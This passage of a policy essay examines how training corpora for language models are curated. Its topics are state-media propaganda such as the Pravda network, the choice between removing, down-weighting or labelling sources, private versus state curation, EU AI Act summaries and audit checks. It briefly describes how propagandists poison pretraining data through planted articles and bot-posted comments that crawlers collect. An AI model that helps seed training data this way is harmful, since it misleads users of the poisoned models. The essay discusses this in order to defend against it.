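None of this shows whether the network has changed what models learn in training. In an appendix to the later study, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note that all the chatbots they tested could search the web. So a chatbot can repeat a Pravda article it has just found, even if its developer removed the whole network from the training corpus. Web search could also explain the finding in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) that chatbots were still citing banned Russian media in July.

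There is better evidence that planted text gets into training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, along with signs that models had learned from them. Propagandists may not need their own websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that automated accounts can post comments on public discussion pages, and crawlers copy those comments with the rest of the page. Together with the Llama 2 experiment, these findings make successful seeding plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much the network has changed a commercial model through its training data.

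### Deciding which sources to distrust

A developer who wants to remove state media first has to decide what counts as state media. State Media Monitor sorts outlets into seven levels based on their funding, ownership, governance and editorial control. This is more careful than treating all public money as a sign of propaganda, but ratings can change. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the parent agency of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, from independent to controlled. A curator who applied the new rating to the whole archive would delete reports from when the agency was still rated independent.

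A rating for a whole outlet is also weak evidence about a particular article. State Media Monitor classes Al Jazeera, which belongs to Qatar's state-backed media group, as controlled. Removing Al Jazeera from the corpus would delete the researchers' essay on the Pravda network, even though the essay has nothing to do with Qatar's interests.

Government control is sometimes a poor reason to remove a source. A health ministry is part of the government, but it is also the best authority on which vaccines its country offers children and at what age. A smaller study by Waight and colleagues of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries suggests that official health information shapes models' answers much as state media does. That influence benefits a parent who asks a chatbot when a child's next vaccination is due. The same ministry may be a bad source on whether it hid an outbreak, so a curator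 should trust it more on its rules than on its performance.

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026) went further than most developers in removing state propaganda from the training data for TildeOpen, their model for 34 European languages. They first blocked web domains banned under European Union law or by Latvia's media regulator, but still found a good deal of pro-Kremlin and anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

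Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects therefore over-represents the government's view, because people who disagree can't safely write. This is a serious argument against the idea that an unfiltered corpus reflects public opinion.

The remedy fits the argument badly, though, because grouping documents by subject doesn't separate propaganda from dissent. The filter probably deleted exiled journalists' reports on the war and gay Russians' accounts of their own lives, which are views that Russian law suppresses. Bergmanis and colleagues concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They didn't test the model for political bias or train an unfiltered version for comparison, so we don't know whether the filter worked.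 They also relied partly on government lists. Those lists are public and an EU court has upheld the sanctions, but a developer who uses them still lets some governments decide which of another government's publications a model may be trained on.

### Removal, weighting, labels and added text

Instead of removing state-media pages, a curator can give them less weight in training, label each with its publisher, or add independent text. The table compares the likely effects on three difficult kinds of material.

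| Treatment | Official text copied onto other sites | A language with few publishers | Health ministry pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove listed sites | Stays | Loses much of its news | Lost if the list includes ministries |
| Give listed sites less weight | Stays at full weight | Keeps its news, but the model learns less from it | The model learns less from them |
| Label the source | Stays, usually without a label | Keeps all its news | Kept, with the ministry's name |
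| Add independent text | Becomes a smaller share | Gains most, if such text exists | Kept |

A blocklist of known government and press sites would have missed nearly 88% of the matching documents in CulturaX, because they came from other sites. Matching the text itself would find more of them, but it would also catch foreign reports that quote an official statement to question it.

**Lower weighting** is easy to adjust. If state media makes up a share *s* of a corpus and each of its pages counts *w* times as much as any other, its new share is:

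*ws* / (*ws* + 1 − *s*).

Li and colleagues found that state media supplies 7.8% of Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus. Counting each of those pages as a quarter of a page would reduce the share to about 2.1%. To get the same result by adding text, a developer would need about 5.8 million new Belarusian pages from other sources, and the corpus has only 2.1 million Belarusian pages now. Repeating the existing pages from other sources is easier. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text in small languages up to 2.5 times. Doing that here would reduce the share to about 3.3%, though with more risk of memorisation.

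Text added to a corpus also has to be independent of governments, and balancing one government's text against another's isn't enough. Li and colleagues gave four older models state-media articles to use in answering questions about 251 disputed territories. The models' answers were more consistent across languages when the articles came from all the countries claiming a territory than when they came from one. But these answers agreed least with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy. The models were given the articles as reference material rather than trained on them, so the effect in training may differ.

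An unfiltered corpus can also favour one side because that side published more. Li and colleagues' sample included about 216,000 English-language articles from outlets controlled by Russia and 4,000 from outlets controlled by Ukraine. One Russian article said that Crimea had "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said that Russia had annexed it. A developer who included all the articles would unintentionally give the Russian version much more weight.

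**Source labels** involve the least judgement, because critics can check a fact such as "published by Xinhua, China's state news agency". Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the Nature paper, warns in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A model trained with source labels could instead learn that certain claims come mainly from certain governments, and tell users so. Experiments with toxicity labels suggest that models can learn such associations, but the studies of state media did not test source labels.

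These differences suggest labels as the default, giving the publisher's name and the date on every page where the curator can establish them. Lower weighting makes sense when one government supplies a large share of the political news in a language, provided the curator publishes the weights and does not apply them to practical information such as vaccine schedules. Removal is easiest to justify for networks that mass-produce articles to mislead machines, because the curator can judge conduct instead of opinions and apply the same rule to every government.

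Languages with few publishers need the most care. In the corpus that Li and colleagues studied, state media supplies 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic pages. All the Māori and Scottish Gaelic state media came from independent public broadcasters, so removing it would delete about one page in fifteen but no government-controlled news. Most of the Uyghur state media came from government-controlled outlets. A model still needs those pages to learn Uyghur well, but a developer who keeps them should label them and look for text by Uyghur writers abroad. If there is too little such text, the model's answers should include a warning that its Uyghur sources are one-sided.

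## Curation by companies and civil society

Whether a curator labels a source, gives it less weight or removes it, someone has to set the rules. The argument for leaving this to companies, universities and charities, and keeping governments out of it, has four premises:

1. Every developer has to keep some text and discard the rest.
2. Someone has to set the criteria.
3. States have the power and the motive to suppress dissent.
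4. The public can criticise private curators and replace them.

Private curators may choose badly, but their mistakes are easier for people to discover and escape than a government's.

### How well the premises hold

Developers clearly have to select their training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the AI company Reflection cut its English and technical web text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion by removing near-duplicates and low-quality pages. A developer can do this without trying to remove cruelty or prejudice, so the need for selection doesn't by itself justify filtering for conduct. In practice, however, filtering for quality overlaps with filtering for conduct. Reflection tested its quality classifier on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. Its staff, like anyone who scores pages for quality, had to decide whether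 a taboo subject makes a page worse.

Someone has to decide what counts as undesired behaviour, even if software applies the criteria or material is labelled instead of deleted. That doesn't mean one body must decide for everyone.

The evidence about states' motives is strong. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also list reports of political interference with models in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. They cite Freedom House, which rates political freedom and has found that internet freedom worldwide has declined for 15 years in a row.

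Company owners can have political motives too, as the Grok episode showed, and courts restrain democratic governments. The main difference is that an owner can slant one company's models, while a government can order every developer in the country to remove the same articles and can punish the people who wrote them. If a well-meaning government builds a system for approving training data, its successors will inherit it.

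The weakest premise in the argument for private curation is that the public can criticise curators and replace them. At present, outsiders have limited ability to inspect curators or choose between them. Critics need to know what a curator removed, but Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports found developers becoming more secretive about filtering. Customers can easily switch chatbots, but they can't tell whether the next company excluded the same forums.

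### Objections to private curators

**Few companies train leading models.** Ball and Hackemann describe an oligopoly, mostly of companies in the United States and China, that high costs protect from new competitors. Most of that cost is for training. Curation is much cheaper, so a university or charity can build a corpus and let others train on it. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, already supplies text to many of the largest companies. But a company can filter a civic corpus again before using it, so civic curation only partly offsets the oligopoly's control over training data.

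**Governments press companies informally.** A company that wants to sell in China must follow Chinese censorship law, and Ball and Hackemann recall that Google and others once censored their search results to do so. They warn that a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest government's rules to all its users than to adapt its models to each country. Direct state control wouldn't solve this, because it would replace pressure that a company can resist or expose with orders it must obey. The problem is a better argument for including some curators who have no product to sell and work in several countries than for state control.

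A company that curates training data has its own interests, and might remove criticism of itself as readily as slurs. In the United States, the law may not help. Ball and Hackemann point out that the First Amendment may even protect a private owner who manipulates a model. Users' best protection is a rival model whose owner has different interests.

Campaign groups know things that engineers don't, such as which harmless-looking phrases have become slurs, but they are unelected and have their own causes and donors. Librarians are unelected too, and people accept their choices partly because other libraries exist. A group's lack of accountability matters most when it both decides what counts as harmful and finds it. A charity that looks for child abuse images uses a definition written by a legislature, but a group that lists hateful websites usually writes its own. A developer who wants help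 with hate speech should therefore treat such a list as advice and consult groups that disagree with one another.

When many companies use the same blocklist, the errors of the organisation that maintains it spread to all of them. Filtering C4 with Shutterstock's word list removed some discussions of gay life from the dataset. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that lists web addresses of child abuse images, added a Wikipedia article to its list because the article showed the cover of a 1976 rock album. Most large British internet providers used the list, so their customers lost access to the article until the charity reversed its decision four days later.

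That reversal also shows an advantage of shared lists, since one correction fixed the mistake for everyone. It came quickly because readers noticed the missing page, but they wouldn't notice a page missing from a training corpus. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, call for shared training-data filters for weapons-relevant material and images of child abuse. Those are sensible places to start because agreement about these targets is unusually wide. But if every developer adopted the blocklist of biological terms from *Deep Ignorance* without a second check, the same harmless news reports would disappear from every model's training data.

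### What existing arrangements have achieved

Company policies are the most common arrangement and the hardest to assess. In its system card for GPT-4o (2024), OpenAI listed hateful content, violence, child abuse material and weapons information among the material it filtered out. It added that most of the effective measures come after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context. Its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training text mentions filtering only "for quality and safety". Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". A reader can't tell from phrases like these whether a filter would remove a civil essay on immigration.

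ROOTS is the best-known corpus built by a community. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, used it to train Bloom, a model with 176 billion parameters. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe BigScience hackathons where groups of language researchers chose web domains to include. Laurençon and colleagues report in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2022) that ROOTS contained 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages, 13 of them programming languages. About 62% came from sources that participants had picked and documented. The rest came from a web crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for their languages.

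This let Vietnamese speakers, rather than engineers in California, decide which Vietnamese pages were bad. The main limitation was scale, as Olmo 3's deduplicated pool of web text is about 23 times as large. The volunteers were also mostly researchers, who don't represent other speakers of their languages. The project was free of state direction, but it did use state money, because BigScience trained Bloom on a French public supercomputer.

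**Dolma**, the corpus used to train the early Olmo models, contains about three trillion tokens. The Allen Institute published it with the code that produced it. The institute took the unusual step of checking its toxicity classifier on several English dialects, but this didn't reveal every fault. Because the classifier was public, Stranisci and Hardmeier were later able to find a gender gap in what it removed.

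LAION-5B is a collection of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child abuse. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the collection, withdrew it and compared its links with lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group. Such lists contain hashes, short codes computed from image files, so a curator can recognise a known image without looking at it or keeping a copy. LAION released the cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, about one in 2.5 million.

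Few filters are as precise as hash matching, but it catches only images that someone has already identified, and it did not change the models that developers had trained on the old collection. It also helps little with undesired conduct in text, because a hash that identifies one scanned copy of a racist pamphlet will miss another pamphlet that makes the same argument in different words.

**Collective Constitutional AI** was a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants fell into two groups by their votes, and the organisers built a constitution from statements that had support in both. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public version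 was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias on a standard test.

The participants were all in one country, and Anthropic's staff decided how to turn their statements into principles. The constitution was also used in post-training, not to choose documents for a corpus. A more basic problem is that seeking consensus leaves out whatever divides people. Neither the statement that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first nor the statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare had enough support across the groups to be included. A filter for hate or ideological harm can't leave such questions open, because it has to keep or delete each document. A similar panel could still be useful if curators gave it actual documents to judge, such as the wife's testimony or the immigration essay, and published the votes.

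### A limited role for the state

Private curation works badly without some help from the state. Only a legislature can define which images are criminal, and a charity needs legal permission to handle those images to compile a list of them. Companies that gain nothing from describing their filters will seldom do so unless the law requires it. Courts are also needed to decide whether an official's request to a company was really a threat, and to hear challenges to the laws themselves.

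The first of these roles is the easiest to abuse. If developers must remove whatever is illegal, a government can expand what they must remove by passing a law, such as Thailand's law making it a crime to insult the king. The European Commission's examples of illegal training content include terrorist content as well as child abuse material, and governments disagree much more about who is a terrorist than about what counts as an abuse image. A safer rule would require removal only if a court could confirm that the item itself breaks a public law, and if that law passes the human-rights test.

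Disclosure is less dangerous because it doesn't require anyone to remove particular content. The largest test so far of whether it works is in the European Union.

### What companies publish under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

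Few companies published the required summaries of their training content until enforcement was near. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026 after an exhaustive search. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official said that month that larger companies had been more hesitant to share information than some smaller ones.

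The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase, although companies also released many new models during the year.

AIAL has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. These are some of the results:

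| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| PLLuM-12B | Poland's digital ministry | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

All seven summaries that earned an A+ for usefulness came from small companies or public and open-source projects. These groups have far less money than OpenAI or Google, so cost is a poor excuse for a vague summary. Companies with more to lose from copyright suits or competitors have a stronger reason to be vague, though.

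The details in AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explain the low grades. Most companies mentioned Common Crawl without specifying which dated version they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. None listed the websites it had crawled, although the template requires the largest ones. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did. The summary for xAI's Grok didn't mention removing child abuse material.

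The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that the Commission had contacted developers with no published summary. Enforcement may remain slow, since a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030.

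Even a perfect summary would reveal little about how companies filter out undesired behaviour. The European Commission deliberately lets them keep "the precise manner" in which they curate data confidential. A company must describe in general terms how it removes illegal content, but that section doesn't cover other choices about which data to use. A company that deleted every lawful essay against immigration could therefore complete the section without mentioning the deletions. If a company used only part of a large public dataset, it must indicate its general approach to choosing that part, but a phrase such as "filtered for quality" might be enough.

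The list of websites would help a little. A company has to name the domains that make up the top tenth by amount of text, so critics could notice if a major newspaper were missing. A dissident's blog would probably be too small to appear on the list even if the company had kept every page. The reported text size is also vague, since one band runs from a billion tokens to ten trillion. Open Future, which had proposed exact figures for size and composition, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission watered down the detail.

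The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people enforce rights such as copyright, so it does little to expose political filtering. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue more generally that data-transparency rules often miss their aims because their designers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. They compare such rules to nutrition labels. An ingredient list can help someone with an allergy, but it doesn't show what the cook discarded, and a summary of training data may not show what a developer filtered out.

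### Checks that could expose political control

To distinguish curation from political control, outsiders need to know what a filter removed and how the removal changed the model. The table lists seven checks and the extent to which each exists.

| Check | What it could reveal | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Whether the definition covers opinions | In full for some open corpora, in general phrases for most large companies |
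| Sampled record of deletions | Whether the filter follows its criteria | A few research projects, and C4, whose unfiltered version is public |
| Removal rates by group and viewpoint | Whether one side loses more text | Outside studies of gender, origin and dialect, but very little on viewpoint |
| Paired small models | What the filter does to answers | Common in research and inside companies, but rarely for politics |
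| Appeals | Individual mistakes | Some lists of abuse images, but hardly any lawful text |
| Independent audit | Whether the other reports are true | Open corpora, while regulators have some powers over closed ones |
| Several competing corpora | What one curator left out | Yes, though many draw on Common Crawl |

By publishing a random sample of its deleted documents, a company lets outsiders put an upper limit on the share that was political. If a share *q* of all deletions were political, a random sample of *n* would contain no political documents with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *q* ≈ 3/*n*. So if a sample of 3,000 contains none, an outsider can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of all deletions were political.

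That would be good evidence against a broad political bias, but it would do little to show that nobody had erased a particular event. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist alone flagged about 34.5 million documents, and 0.1% of those is 34,500, which could be most of a corpus's documents about one massacre. Outsiders also need to be able to search the record for a name, date or website. A public index would direct people to racist forums and dangerous recipes, so the company could give auditors the full version and publish only the addresses of news sites, libraries and other ordinary publishers.

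Raw removal rates can mislead. If a filter removes 6% of essays that argue for less immigration and 2% of those that argue for more, it may be removing essays for their opinion, or the first group may contain more slurs. A fairer test compares only essays that readers from different parties have judged civil. If the gap remains among those, the filter is removing essays for their opinion, even if it is labelled as doing something else.

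When developers care about the result, they already measure how much text their filters delete. Reflection ran a common set of quality rules over its web pages on mathematics, code and science, and found that the rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens in each subject, so it wrote separate rules for those subjects. The same procedure would work for African American English or for conservative and socialist magazines.

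A publisher whose pages a filter has wrongly deleted from a corpus needs a way to appeal. Most existing channels, such as the instructions that websites post for crawlers, are for keeping text out. An appeal can't change a finished model, so a successful one would have to correct the filter before the next training run. The company could also publish how many appeals it received and upheld from each kind of publisher, so that others could see whether one kind keeps winning.

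### Why outsiders can't simply trace a behaviour to its source

It would be simpler to start from a slanted answer and look for the documents behind it. Researchers call this training-data attribution. Let *f*(*θ*) be some measure of a trained model *θ*, such as how toxic its output is, and let *θ*₋*z* be the model that would have resulted from training without document *z*. The effect of removing the document is:

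*f*(*θ*₋*z*) − *f*(*θ*).

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate this difference. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) think such estimates could improve curation but describe how they can fail. Their main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the tenth of the documents that seemed most responsible for toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but raised the model's perplexity by 21%.

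Some documents ranked highly only because they shared common words such as "the" with toxic text, and others because of a single odd word in a harmless passage. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and trained the model against only about 2% of tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Tracing can therefore be useful for short passages. But Matlin and colleagues note that the tests all used one corpus, and that an effective change doesn't prove the explanation behind it was right. Adding up the scores of single documents also doesn't give the effect of the whole group, which a critic of a political filter would want to know.

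Attribution has a more basic limit as a check on censorship, because it estimates the influence only of documents in the corpus. If a chatbot describes a minister too kindly, attribution may identify the flattering articles but not the critical ones that were deleted.

A developer can avoid this problem by training a pair of small models that differ only in whether the filter was applied, giving both the same post-training, and asking them the same questions. Reflection already tests every proposed change to its pretraining data on a series of small models, the largest with about 6 billion active parameters. It looks for changes that make training more efficient, and regards differences of less than 5% as noise. Adding a few hundred questions about parties, protests and historical crimes to these tests would take little extra work. The results might not carry over to a much larger model,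 and Reflection got little useful information from its smallest models. Still, a clear difference between the two sets of answers would be a reason to ask the company for an explanation.

### Auditors, tests and rival models

Ball and Hackemann want companies to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and governments and users to preserve competition between models. They also call for better public education about how models can censor and manipulate. They ask the same of alignment researchers, who often treat statements about the ethical impact of their papers as a formality.

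They acknowledge that public oversight fails when a company is beyond the law's reach or when the state is the abuser. An auditor appointed by a ministry won't expose the ministry's list of forbidden events. They therefore recommend tests that anyone can run without the company's cooperation, covering many countries and checking for suppressed facts as well as left- or right-wing bias. Existing tests tend to focus on China or on one country's party politics. The Oversight Board's study of flyers and limericks is a step in this direction, though the Board couldn't tell from the answers alone what had caused the refusals.

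Competition between models also helps expose omissions. If one model can describe an event and another can't, users can see that something is missing without access to either corpus. Ball and Hackemann use the borrowed phrase "Neutrality Through Diversity" for the idea that many imperfect models come closer to neutrality than any single one could. But models whose developers started from the same crawl can share its gaps. When a newspaper blocks Common Crawl's crawler, its reporting can disappear from several rival corpora at once, and comparing the models won't reveal the loss. A civic curator can add most by collecting what the shared crawl lacks, as BigScience's volunteers did when they chose sources in their own languages.
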